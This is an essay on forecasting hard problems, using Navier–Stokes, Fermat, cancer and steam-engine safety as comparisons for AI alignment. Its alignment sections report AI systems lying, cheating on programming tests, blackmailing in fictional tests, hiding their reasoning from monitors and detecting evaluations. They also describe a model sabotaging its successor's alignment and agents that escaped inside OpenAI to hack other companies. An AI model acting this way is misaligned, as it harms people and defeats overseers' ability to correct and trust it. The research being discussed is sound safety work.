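Buckmaster and Alpöge announced their Euler result shortly before midnight on September 7, and OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof the next day. Buckmaster complained that OpenAI had begun its effort only after learning about the pair's work, and asked whether it had trained its model on drafts they had entered into its coding tool. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before publication, but that it can't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck acknowledges in Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that the company's proof follows a method similar to the pair's. Both efforts drew on Córdoba's approach.

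The figure of 88 hours can mislead forecasters because it counts only from the launch of the first agents, the last stage of a program that had been running for at least five years. Human researchers also still chose the variants, moved the agents and passed ideas between groups. The rumor was wrong in detail, since nobody had yet solved a Millennium problem that September, but it led a company with enormous resources to think such problems might be within reach. News of progress can raise a problem's hazard rate by attracting effort, even before anyone publishes. Still, the result surprised the people best placed to predict it, and the same effort would have been impossible a year earlier on any budget.

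#### How the proof works

The equations with an outside force f are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u − νΔu + ∇p = f

where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure and ν its viscosity. The fluid is incompressible, so u must also neither create nor destroy volume. Any such flow satisfies the equation if one simply defines f as whatever the left side comes to. The difficulty is to choose a flow whose speed becomes infinite while f remains smooth, which means that the terms on the left must grow without limit and yet cancel almost perfectly.

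OpenAI's flow starts from rest and develops a narrow vortex that spirals inward and squirts out along its axis. At a time τ before the blow-up, the core's width and height are proportional to √τ and its speed to 1/√τ, apart from small corrections to the exponents. Each time τ falls by a factor of 100, the core becomes ten times smaller in every direction and ten times faster. Its volume falls by a factor of 1,000 and its speed squared rises by a factor of 100, so its energy falls by a factor of ten. The speed can therefore become infinite without infinite energy. The small corrections matter to the proof because they make the core thinner relative to its height as it shrinks, and make it spin faster than friction can slow it.

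The terms do not cancel in the ring around the core, where the vortex has to join the calmer fluid outside. To fix this, the agents added fast ripples to the ring. The ripples' velocity averages to zero, but the momentum they carry does not, because fluid moving outward with extra spin and fluid moving inward with too little spin both carry spin outward. With the right ripples, this transport cancels the part of the imbalance that would become infinite. Repeated corrections remove the smaller errors that remain.

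Mathematicians were soon explaining and using the result. Lei and Ren wrote a readable two-part account, for which they claim no original mathematics, and spend more than 100 pages of the second part on the ripples alone (*Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*, 2026). Tao told The Straits Times that the effort of solving a problem normally teaches people something, and compared using AI to having machines lift the weights at a gym (*OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’*, 2026). The European Mathematical Society nonetheless called the announcement a milestone in the history of mathematics (*EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement*, 2026).

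The solved Navier–Stokes problem contains another that is still unsolved. Clay accepts a proof of any of four statements. Two say that solutions always stay smooth when no outside force acts, and two say that they can break down when a smooth force does. OpenAI proved the latter two. Most experts had left out the force when they described the problem because they assumed it made no difference. Scientific American notes that it is unclear whether the method can work without a force. Bouzekri (2026), in *Local Reynolds number criteria for the regularity of the three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equations*, confirms that the versions without a force remain open. Someone who gave a 5% chance in 2020 of "a Navier–Stokes blow-up by 2030" might have meant a blow-up with a force or without one.

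#### Why engineers still have a turbulence problem

The proof changes nothing for an aircraft designer. A real fluid consists of molecules and cannot reach infinite speed, and the proof concerns a flow designed to break the equations. Designers know which equations to use for ordinary flows, but to solve them directly for turbulent air, a computer has to track eddies of many sizes, from as large as the wing to smaller than a millimeter. By a standard estimate, the computing needed grows with roughly the cube of the Reynolds number, which compares a flow's tendency to keep moving with the friction that slows it. Making a wing ten times longer at the same speed raises the Reynolds number tenfold and the computing needed about a thousandfold.

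Engineers therefore calculate averages, using a method that Osborne Reynolds introduced in 1895, but averaging introduces new unknowns. Suppose the speed at some point is 8 meters per second half the time and 12 the other half. The average is 10, whose square is 100, but the average of the squares is (64 + 144) / 2 = 104. The equations contain products of velocities, so the averaged equations include the extra 4, which they can't determine. Adding an equation for this quantity introduces averages of triple products, which are also unknown. *Learning with Physical Constraints* (2025) describes this as the closure problem, and turbulence modeling as still unresolved. Every practical method closes the equations with an approximation fitted to experiments or detailed simulations.

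These approximations work well enough to design airliners, but they can fail on flows unlike those used to fit them. *Toward a unified data-driven turbulence model through multi-objective learning* (2025) calls current modeling "still crude" and predicts that engineers will depend on it for years, even as computers improve. Turbulence modeling may also have no single solution. *Progressive Mixture-of-Experts with autoencoder routing for continual RANS turbulence modelling* (2026) cites evidence from industry that one simple model for all flows may be difficult to achieve, and proposes adding specialized models as new kinds of flow come up.

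The field's rate of progress is also hard to judge. Structure prediction got a common blind test in 1994, but turbulence modeling notably still lacked a standard benchmark for machine learning when *The Closure Challenge* (McConkey, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) proposed one and reported just three early submissions. If a model that works for most flows appears in 2035, forecasters will have no forty-year record of benchmark results to check for warning signs.

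A single entry for "turbulence" in a list of hard problems is therefore ambiguous. The mathematicians' question about the equations was solved 92 years after Leray's paper, at least in the version with a force, but the engineers' question about prediction is still open 131 years after Reynolds's. A company asking when it will have a reliable tool should compare its problem with the engineers' question, even though the mathematicians' question is the famous one.

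### Fermat's last theorem

Around 1637, Pierre de Fermat wrote in the margin of a book that the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2, and that he had a proof too large to fit there. Nobody has found that proof. Andrew Wiles completed a proof in 1994, after 357 years, so the theorem is a favorite example of how long a problem can stay unsolved.

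Proved cases of Fermat's theorem were easy to count, but their number was a poor guide to how close a full proof was. Fermat himself proved the case n = 4, Leonhard Euler dealt with n = 3 in the eighteenth century, and by the 1850s Ernst Kummer had covered almost every exponent below 100. By 1993, computers had confirmed the theorem for all exponents up to four million. Because there are infinitely many exponents, the share still to be proved had not fallen. Wiles's argument used none of those calculations.

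Effort didn't grow steadily with time either. The German industrialist Paul Wolfskehl left 100,000 marks for a proof, and more than 600 attempts arrived within a year of the prize's announcement in 1908, nearly all from amateurs. Most professional mathematicians of the twentieth century regarded the theorem as an isolated curiosity and worked on other things. An effort clock, which measures a problem's age by the work done on it instead of by years, would have run slowly for much of the century.

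The change came from the study of elliptic curves, which are equations of the form y² = a cubic expression in x. In the 1950s, Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura began to develop a conjecture that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients is modular. Roughly, this means that a highly symmetrical function encodes how many solutions the equation has in certain finite number systems. The conjecture had no apparent connection with Fermat's theorem, but it mattered to much of number theory, and many people were working on it.

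In 1984, Gerhard Frey suggested a connection. If aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ had a solution for some prime p greater than 3, one could use the numbers to write down the elliptic curve

y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ)

and this curve would have such strange properties that it could hardly be modular. Jean-Pierre Serre worked out what remained to be shown, and in 1986 Kenneth Ribet proved it. If Taniyama and Shimura were right, Frey's curve could not exist, so neither could the solution to Fermat's equation. From then on, Fermat's last theorem could take no longer to prove than the conjecture.

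A crude calculation shows how much that should have changed a forecast. If all we know about a problem is that it has been open for t years, one rule of thumb puts the chance that it stays open for another s years at t / (t + s). In 1986, Fermat's problem was 349 years old, so the rule gives a chance of 8 / 357, or about 2%, of a proof in the next eight years. The conjecture was about 31 years old, which gives 8 / 39, or 21%. After Ribet's theorem, a proof of the conjecture would also prove Fermat's theorem, so 21% became a lower limit for Fermat's problem too. Its chance of being solved now depended on a young and active research program, and its own age was no longer useful for forecasting.

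Few experts would have gone as high as 21%. John Coates, Wiles's doctoral supervisor, later admitted that he had thought the conjecture impossible to prove in his lifetime. Many mathematicians took Ribet's result to mean that Fermat's theorem was as hopeless as the conjecture, but it prompted Wiles to start working on the conjecture, which he did for seven years, almost entirely in secret. Anyone could have raised their forecast in 1986 because Ribet's theorem was public, but almost nobody could have known about Wiles's work.

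Wiles announced a proof in June 1993. Referees soon found a serious gap, and for about a year it was unclear whether the argument could be saved. In September 1994, with help from Richard Taylor, Wiles found a way around the gap, and the papers came out in 1995. The Wolfskehl committee, whose rules required a two-year wait after publication, awarded its prize in 1997. A forecast that the theorem would be proved by the end of 1993 would have looked correct for a few months and then wrong. Wiles had proved the conjecture only for the class of curves that Fermat's theorem required, and others proved the remaining cases by 2001.

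### Cancer

In December 1969, campaigners took out a full-page newspaper advertisement with the headline "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer." They suggested doing so by 1976, the country's 200th birthday, and compared the task to the moon landing five months earlier. President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971. Without adjusting for inflation, the annual budget of the National Cancer Institute, the main US funder of cancer research, rose from about $230 million in 1971 to about $760 million in 1976, and is now over $7 billion.

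The moon landing was a poor reference class for curing cancer, because engineers in 1961 already understood the physics of getting to the moon, whereas cancer researchers in 1971 did not know what turned a healthy cell into a cancerous one. They were only beginning to find out in 1976, the year by which campaigners had hoped for a cure. That year, a team including Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus reported that a cancer-causing gene carried by a chicken virus had come from a normal gene in healthy birds.

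Later targets also failed, though they became easier to check. The table uses the age-adjusted US cancer death rate, so an aging population doesn't by itself raise the figures.

| Target | Set by | Result at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A cure by 1976 | Campaigners, 1969 | Death rate slightly higher than in 1971 |
| Half the 1980 death rate by 2000 | National Cancer Institute, mid-1980s | Down by less than 5% |
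| Half the 1990 death rate by 2015 | American Cancer Society, 1996 | Down by about 26% |
| No suffering or death from cancer by 2015 | National Cancer Institute, 2003 | About 596,000 Americans died of cancer that year |

The last target, set in 2003, came from the institute's director, Andrew von Eschenbach, who explained that the goal was to make cancer a disease people could live with, even where doctors couldn't cure it. The 1996 target had the best result. When it was set, the death rate had just started falling, and the people who set it had some idea why. The 2003 target required the decline to speed up enormously and immediately.

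The cancer death rate was about 199 per 100,000 people in 1971, rose to about 215 in 1991, and had fallen to about 142 by 2023. The American Cancer Society estimates that the decline since 1991 has prevented 4.8 million deaths. Much of the decline comes from people giving up smoking, which would not have counted as progress under a plan to find a cure. Screening and better treatment account for most of the rest. The number of deaths per year has still grown because the population is larger and older, from roughly 340,000 in 1971 to about 626,000 expected by the society in 2026.

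Survival figures look even better, but the death rate is a safer measure of progress because earlier detection can raise survival without anyone living longer. About 70% of Americans with a recent cancer diagnosis live at least five years, after allowing for other causes of death, compared with about half in the mid-1970s. But a patient whose tumor will kill them at 70 whatever doctors do counts as a five-year survivor if a scan finds the tumor at 64, and not if doctors find it at 67.

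Averages also hide large differences between cancers. One example is leukemia, whose cure Kahneman and Tversky considered too unusual a problem to forecast from similar cases. Leukemia is several diseases, and no single date marks the discovery of an effective cure for all of them. In the early 1960s, most children with the most common childhood form died of it. About 90% now survive at least five years, largely because doctors learned to combine and time drugs that mostly already existed. Chronic myeloid leukemia, a slow-growing form in adults, had a five-year survival rate of about 22% in the mid-1970s. Researchers traced it to a single abnormal protein, and in 2001 regulators approved imatinib, a pill that blocks the protein. The survival rate is now about 70%. Acute myeloid leukemia has many genetic causes, and only about a third of patients survive five years.

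The same is true of solid tumors. Cisplatin, a drug introduced in the 1970s, made most advanced testicular cancers curable, and a vaccine can now prevent most cervical cancers, but the five-year survival rate for pancreatic cancer is still about 13%. Each of these diseases has its own hazard rate, and the total moves smoothly only because it combines many separate advances and failures.

For a problem like this, a forecaster can do better by predicting the level of some measure, such as the death rate, than the date of a solution. The cancer death rate fell by about 34% between 1991 and 2023, or 1.3% a year. If that continues, it will reach half its 1991 level around 2044. New treatments could speed up the decline and obesity could slow it, but the forecast starts from more than thirty years of data. A forecast of the year cancer will be cured has no such trend to start from, and anyone who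 made one in 1971 had to guess what a cure would be.

### Four patterns

The early signs below are easier to recognize in hindsight, and four famous cases are far too few to estimate a base rate.

| Problem | Posed | Best early sign | What gave way | What remains | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein folding | About 1960 | Contact accuracy more than doubled by 2016 | Deep learning matched experiments for most single proteins in 2020 | How proteins fold and move, and some large assemblies | Measured climb |
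| Turbulence | 1895 for prediction, 1934 for the equations | Blow-ups with an irregular force by 2023 | AI agents proved a blow-up with a smooth force in 2026 | Blow-up without a force, and affordable prediction of real flows | Split problem |
| Fermat's last theorem | 1637 | Ribet's theorem in 1986 | Wiles proved enough of the modularity conjecture in 1994 | Nothing of the theorem itself | Sudden link |
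| Cancer | 1971, as a US national campaign | A falling death rate after 1991 | Some cancers became curable or preventable, and fewer people smoked | Many cancers, including most pancreatic ones | Gradual decline |

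## Choosing comparisons for open alignment problems

Arguments about when alignment will be solved often rest on a single comparison, such as protein folding or cancer, each of which resembles alignment in several respects. It is safer to start by listing the features that plausibly determine how fast a problem is solved and scoring alignment on each. The forecaster can then look for several classes of past problems with similar scores, noting why each class qualifies and where it fits badly so that other people can dispute specific points.

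### Six features

The checklist below rests on judgment, since nobody has tested one like it on a large sample of problems.

1. Can people check a solution? Referees soon found the gap in Wiles's first proof because mathematicians agree on what a proof is. Where experts can't tell good answers from bad ones, the bad ones pile up.
2. Can they measure partial progress? A measure helps researchers drop failing methods early, provided it tracks the part that is hard. Contact scores did this for protein folding, but the count of proved exponents did not do it for Fermat's theorem.
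3. Does the target stay fixed? Fermat's equation is the same as it was in 1637. A way of supervising this year's AI systems may not work on next year's.
4. Does the problem split into parts? Parts let many groups work at once and bring early successes, as with childhood leukemia. The slowest part still sets the date for the whole.
5. Can people survive failures and learn from them? Engineers learn from a collapsed bridge, but only if somebody is left to investigate and knows that it collapsed.
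6. Does an opponent adapt? Bacteria evolve resistance and hackers study security patches, so solutions wear out. Proteins don't change shape to defeat the people predicting them.

It would be a mistake to add the scores up, because one bad score can outweigh five good ones.

### From the steam engine to P versus NP

The best-known scale of alignment's difficulty is a graph by Chris Olah, a cofounder of the AI developer Anthropic. It runs from trivial problems through the steam engine and the Apollo program to P versus NP, the open question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check.

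Some people read the marks on this scale as amounts of work, so alignment in a "steam engine" world needs about as many hours of labor as the steam engine did. *How hard a problem is alignment* (2026) instead counts only the work on safety, because for a long time engines ran well but often exploded and killed people.

An alignment problem's place on the difficulty scale doesn't tell us how long it will take to solve. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published its first boiler code in 1915, 217 years later. Apollo took eight years from President Kennedy's speech to the landing. Steam engine safety ranks as easier than Apollo but took about 27 times as long, largely because so few people worked on it for most of that time, while Apollo employed about 400,000 at its peak. Comparing an alignment problem to the steam engine therefore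 doesn't imply that it will be solved soon, because forecasters would also need to measure how much effort goes into it over time.

The table scores Olah's three marks on the checklist and adds computer security, which is not on the graph.

| Feature | Boiler safety | Apollo | P versus NP | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution checkable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: a break-in proves failure, but nothing proves success |
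| Partial progress measurable | Yes | Yes | Hardly | Partly |
| Fixed target | Partly, since pressures rose | Yes | Yes | No |
| Splits into parts | Yes | Yes | Not in any known way | Yes |
| Failures survivable | Yes, for society | Yes, for the program | Yes | Mostly |
| Adapting opponent | No | No | No | Yes |

None of the marks on Olah's graph involves an opponent. If AI systems learn to recognize tests and hide what they are doing, alignment's most awkward feature will be that it has an opponent, as computer security does. Security experts ask how often attackers get in and how much damage they do, and rarely ask when their problem will be solved. Their approach is closer to tracking a cancer death rate than to waiting for a proof.

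Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios for how difficult AI safety could be. In the optimistic one, techniques that already existed in 2023, such as training models on human feedback, are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, people cannot control a system much more capable than themselves, and so must not build it. The company did not assume that any one scenario was correct and planned research that would be useful in all three.

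These scenarios describe ways the world might be and include no past cases, so they can't supply a base rate. Anthropic also warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. Suppose a forecaster considers the optimistic and pessimistic scenarios equally likely, and would expect well-behaved models today with a probability of 90% in the first and 60% in the second. Seeing well-behaved models then raises the probability of the optimistic scenario from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. If today's models would be equally likely to behave well in both scenarios, their good behavior shouldn't change the forecast.

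### Which hard parts have appeared so far

Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, uses Olah's scale in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025). He thinks current models are pretty well aligned. If alignment only required training away bad behavior that people can easily detect, he would rate it about as hard as the steam engine and expect to succeed. He worries because researchers have barely encountered the problems that could make alignment as hard as Apollo. He doubts it is as hard as P versus NP, though he thinks it could come close.

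One of those parts is supervising systems smarter than their supervisors. People can fix a mistake and check again if they can see what went wrong by reading a transcript, but otherwise they have no correct answer to compare with. In November 2025, Hubinger judged that people could still understand what models were doing by reviewing it directly. Mathematics has since moved some way past that point. In August 2026, Buckmaster and Alpöge had a computer-checked result before they had a readable one. But mathematicians can fall back on proof checkers, which are not available to people supervising most other kinds of work.

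The other part is making sure that models behave well for the right reasons, so that they will also behave well where nobody can check. In early 2024, Hubinger listed three ways this could fail and gave each a probability of being catastrophic:

- Training a model to predict text could by itself produce an agent with bad goals (5–10%). He has since cut this to 1–5%, because larger models trained this way have remained predictors.
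- Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, could bring out a misaligned character that the model picked up from its reading (10–15%). This has happened, but so far such characters have given themselves away, often by writing their bad reasoning down.
- Heavy training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, could reward models for gathering money and influence and for protecting themselves (20–25%). He still considers this the most worrying of the three, and said that developers had hardly begun such training.

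So the evidence has mainly reduced the danger that he was least worried about. This affects any base rate drawn from alignment's short history, because the failures that developers have fixed were mostly ones that models displayed openly. A forecaster who computes a rate from those fixes is sampling the easier problems.

### One try or many

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that developers will get only one critical try. They can experiment freely on weak systems, but the first system able to overpower humanity must already be aligned, because a failure would leave nobody to try again. *The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025), which Yudkowsky coauthored, concludes that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably lead to human extinction. It expects developers to have little time to practice on systems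 near the dangerous level, and points out that in one year, AI went from never beating the weakest Go professionals to never losing to the strongest.

If Yudkowsky is right, nearly all past engineering is a poor comparison for alignment, because engineers could fail and try again. NASA redesigned the Apollo capsule after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, and boiler makers had thousands of explosions to learn from. Landing a probe on another planet is a closer match because nobody can go and repair it, but engineers can still use what they learn from a failed mission on the next one. *How hard a problem is alignment* measures the field's progress against Yudkowsky's 2022 *List of Lethalities*. It is more hopeful about what researchers have achieved than he is about the outcome, but still gives "Very likely not" as its answer to whether they will finish in time.

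A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* argued that developers will get many tries at alignment. The commenter reasoned that no single model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage, because models are expensive to train and have improved smoothly. Developers can learn from a badly behaved model as bridge builders learn from a collapse, and each aligned model can help align a slightly smarter successor.

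Hubinger agreed that a single new model is unlikely to be able to take over the world. He is more worried about sabotage. Developers will probably use each model to help design the next, and a misaligned model could align its successor to itself, leaving any takeover to a later and more capable model. People would survive that failure at first, but they might not notice it and so might not learn from it.

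The plan of using each model to align the next depends on every step working. If each step has a 99% chance of preserving good values, ten steps in a row succeed about 90% of the time. At 95%, they succeed about 60% of the time. Catching a bad generation and retraining it improves these odds, while a model that hides its aims could worsen them.

Hubinger expects the steps to get harder because he thinks the gap in ability between successive models is growing. Another commenter replied that this depends on the unit. If successive models can handle tasks that take a person one, two, four and eight hours, the gap doubles each time when measured in hours but stays constant when measured in doublings. Scores that combine many benchmarks have risen roughly in a straight line. Nobody has shown which unit best tracks the difficulty of supervision, so a forecaster can say that the problem is changing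 as models improve, but not how fast.

*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* describes when the idea of one critical try would not really apply. Making a superintelligent system accept correction would have to be fairly easy, and AI would have to improve slowly enough for methods tested on weaker systems to work on superintelligent ones. The essay expresses less confidence than Hubinger does that developers would succeed even in an easy world, unless they and governments take the risk of extinction more seriously.

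The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence for each side. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. Everyone survived, and investigations followed. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability researchers now put significant effort into finding out why models misbehaved in such cases. But outsiders learned only in August that the OpenAI incident was much worse than the company's first account had implied. So far, people have survived failures and learned from them, though sometimes late.

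### Leike's easier target

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team and now works at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that the problem increasingly looks solvable. Early in 2025 he was nervous because models trained heavily with reinforcement learning were lying, cheating on programming tests and resorting to blackmail in fictional scenarios. By the end of the year, simple changes to training had removed much of this behavior.

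Leike's main evidence is automated auditing. An AI auditor puts a model in a situation, such as working as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to draw it into bad behavior. Another model then judges the transcript. By this measure, the Claude model from September 2025 was much better aligned than those from May, and the one from November was better still. Models from OpenAI and Google also improved. Some models can detect that they are being tested, but Leike's best guess is that this explains only a small part of the improvement in Anthropic's models.

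Leike agrees with Hubinger that supervising superhuman systems is unsolved, but he thinks people can hand the problem to a model if they can build one that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. People can still understand such a model's work because it is in their own field. In terms of the checklist, Leike replaces a moving target with a fixed one that people can check. Hubinger supports this plan but warns that aligning the automated researcher may already require solving some of the hard parts, and that a race between developers may leave that researcher too little time.

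There is good evidence that AI can do the parts of alignment research where progress is measurable. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had automated researchers work on ten problems that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception and flattery. Their best methods reduced the problems significantly, worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and beat methods from 28 experienced people who had up to eight hours each. The study chose these problems because benchmarks can show whether a fix works without relying on fallible human judgment. Chen and colleagues contrast them with scalable oversight, where supervision is hard.

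Leike reports that Anthropic's research on scalable oversight concentrated for much of 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear right answer, and didn't make much progress. Researchers can score some supervision methods by how much of the performance gap between a weak supervisor and a strong model they recover. If the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the strong model is capable of 80%, and the method gets it to 75%, the method has recovered three-quarters of the gap. Calculating that share requires an answer key, which hard fuzzy tasks don't have.

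A reader of *Alignment is not solved* also pointed out that science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model tend to make the same ones. If five independent reviewers each miss a flaw 20% of the time, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases, but five copies with the same blind spot could all miss it 20% of the time. Leike's target may therefore be harder to check than it looks, because every stage of research involves judgment and people can't review all of it.

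How hard people try also matters. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) reports AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's view that political will for international coordination and significant investment in safety could cut the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. A forecaster who accepts this view has to predict political will and investment as well as scientific progress.

### How well alignment training generalizes

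Hubinger and Leike could settle part of their disagreement by finding out how reliably good behavior carries over from training to unfamiliar situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional tests that gave a model the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, misbehaved 22% of the time on average. The researchers then gave it different kinds of extra training. The table lists the amount of training material in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

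| Extra training | Amount | Misbehavior in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

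The last two rows have the same test score but are not equally good evidence. Training on situations close to the tests did not improve results on separate audits, and Kutasov and colleagues call it risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. The model that gave advice did better on the broader audit, although its training looked much less like the tests. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, combined with stories about AIs behaving well, cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. Further experiments found that the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

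A forecaster could not have told the narrow fix from the broad one from the test scores alone. Only tests that developers have not trained on can measure progress in alignment, and each test becomes less useful once they train on it.

Earlier training also affects what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents discussing how the models should behave. Two models could then receive identical alignment training and still end up with different values, depending on which documents they were first trained on. This gives developers a useful tool, but it also means they can't infer a model's values from the examples of good behavior they trained it on.

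Lindsey, writing seven months after Kutasov and colleagues, is less encouraging. Alignment training often generalizes poorly, and attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Monitoring is also getting harder. One of Anthropic's newest models, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. The misaligned models that Hubinger described in 2025 often revealed their misalignment in their written reasoning, and he expected later models to hide it better.

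These findings are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues show that some training carries over surprisingly far, and Lindsey's account suggests that developers can't yet count on it. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and medium-sized models and acknowledge that their tests can't rule out situations in which Claude would do serious harm.

*Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could go rogue and succeed. These are the most important situations to test and also the hardest, because developers can't safely put a powerful model in one to see what it does. They have to extrapolate from situations where the model could not succeed, and a capable model may be able to tell the difference.

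### Choosing a class to get the answer you want

A checklist makes it harder for forecasters to fool themselves, but they still can. With six features, there are 63 ways to choose which ones a comparison has to match. A forecaster who wants an early date can require measurable progress and choose protein folding, while one who wants a late date can require an adapting opponent and choose computer security. Each requirement is reasonable, so an outsider may not notice that the forecaster started from the answer. Forecasters can check for this by asking whether they would have kept the class if it had given the opposite result. Writing down the classes and their weights before computing any rates is a stronger check.

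Loose use of the term "outside view" makes it easier to misuse. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo lists methods he had heard people call the outside view, including using reference classes, extending a trend, deferring to a crowd, correcting for a suspected bias by guesswork, and doubting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. One well-known model of AI timelines appears on both his outside-view and inside-view lists. He felt that only about 20% of uses of the term involved reference classes. He complains that the good record of reference classes gives the other methods undeserved authority, and he recommends naming the specific method instead of using the term.

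By Kokotajlo's standard, Olah's marks are analogies, because a reference class needs more cases and a closer resemblance. To build a reference class around Apollo, a forecaster would have to collect large government programs with a fixed technical goal, including failed ones that few people remember. Apollo alone is a biased choice because people remember it for having worked.

A later reviewer of the essay agreed that people should say which method they mean, but objected to a permanent ban, because remembering to take the outside view had often improved the reviewer's predictions. Another reader saw a real distinction between the two lists, since people use the outside methods to find patterns and the inside ones to find mechanisms.

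Kokotajlo's essay also criticizes the habit of applying several methods and averaging them with intuitive weights, which is close to the procedure recommended here. He says forecasting tournaments did not show this to be the right approach. The weights are a matter of judgment, but writing them down limits what a forecaster can claim. Suppose one class implies a 10% chance of a solution by 2035 and another implies 60%. To forecast above 50%, the forecaster has to put more than 80% of the weight on the second class and defend that in public. To go above 60%, the forecaster needs another class or an argument from the details of the problem. Critics can attack either one, which they can't do with a bare statement that alignment is like Apollo.

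### Three problems, three profiles

Alignment problems have different scores, so no single reference class fits them all. The table compares scalable oversight and interpretability with a theoretical program at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for mathematical ways to explain what AI models do.

| Feature | Scalable oversight | Interpretability | ARC's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution checkable | Partly, with planted flaws | Partly, with planted hidden goals | Yes, once someone states exactly what to prove |
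| Partial progress measurable | Only where there are answer keys | For detecting known problems, less so for full understanding | Hardly |
| Fixed target | No | Partly | Mostly |
| Splits into parts | Yes, by type of work | Yes | Yes |
| Failures survivable | So far | Yes, unless people rely on a wrong explanation | Yes, during research |
| Adapting opponent | Likely, with capable models | Possible | No, during research |

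Computer security is a candidate reference class for scalable oversight because both involve a moving target and an opponent. Financial auditing is another, because auditors check people who know the business better than they do and may want to mislead them. Contests such as the one for predicting protein structures fit only the tasks with answer keys. It also helps to note which way each class is likely to mislead. Computer security may make progress on oversight look slower than it will be, because developers can retrain an AI system, copy it, inspect it and run it through the same situation a thousand times, and defenders can't do this with hackers. Auditing may make oversight look too easy, because auditors are about as intelligent as the people they audit.

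The aims of interpretability research have changed, so a forecaster has to say which aim the forecast is about. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it can measure progress. Anthropic's team has made a similar shift toward uses that could improve safety within about 18 months. Protein structure prediction is a reasonable comparison for a measurable goal such as detecting a particular kind of deception. Neuroscience may be a closer comparison for fully understanding a model. Biologists published the wiring of a small worm's 302 neurons in 1986 and still can't fully predict the worm's behavior from that wiring.

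That comparison is probably too pessimistic, because researchers can read and change every number in an AI model, which biologists can't do with a worm. The parts may also be simpler than most researchers assumed. *David Africa's Shortform* (2026) summarizes an essay by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who found that about 90% of the neurons in one model seemed to have one main job and only 2–4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. Africa describes this as a working hypothesis. Hubinger gives another reason for hope, which is that a more capable model can get better at acting aligned during a test, but it isn't clear that it also gets better at not thinking about the fact that it is acting.

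ARC has divided its goal into parts. One is a way to handle the messy range of inputs a real chatbot receives. Another is a mathematically well-defined function that scores how good an output is, even if it is too slow for practical use. If everything works, developers could in principle describe the algorithms inside a model during training, flag deception and train against it.

Lists of open mathematical conjectures are the natural reference class for the proofs that such a theory needs, and the AI proofs of 2026 suggest that past solution times may overestimate how long proofs now take. But those conjectures already have precise statements, and ARC's researchers still have to formulate some of their problems precisely. The time needed to find a good definition may have little to do with the time needed to find a proof. A method with a proof might also be too slow to run on a real model.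 A forecast for this program therefore needs separate reference classes for stating the problems, proving the results, and making the methods fast enough to use.

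## Turning a list of past problems into a base rate

Suppose a reference class contains five problems. Researchers solved three of them, after 10, 40 and 100 years, and the other two are still open after 50 and 120 years. The mean wait for the three solved problems is 50 years. That is too short an estimate for the whole class, because it leaves out the two open (censored) problems, which have gone a combined 170 years without a solution.

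The calculation used earlier for the Millennium problems counts those years too, dividing the number of solutions by the total time the problems stood open:

3 / (10 + 40 + 100 + 50 + 120) = 3 / 320 = 0.0094

The hazard rate is therefore just under 1% a year. If the rate is constant, the mean wait is its reciprocal, 320 / 3, or about 107 years, more than twice the first answer. Counting both open problems as solved today gives a mean of 64 years, which is still much too short.

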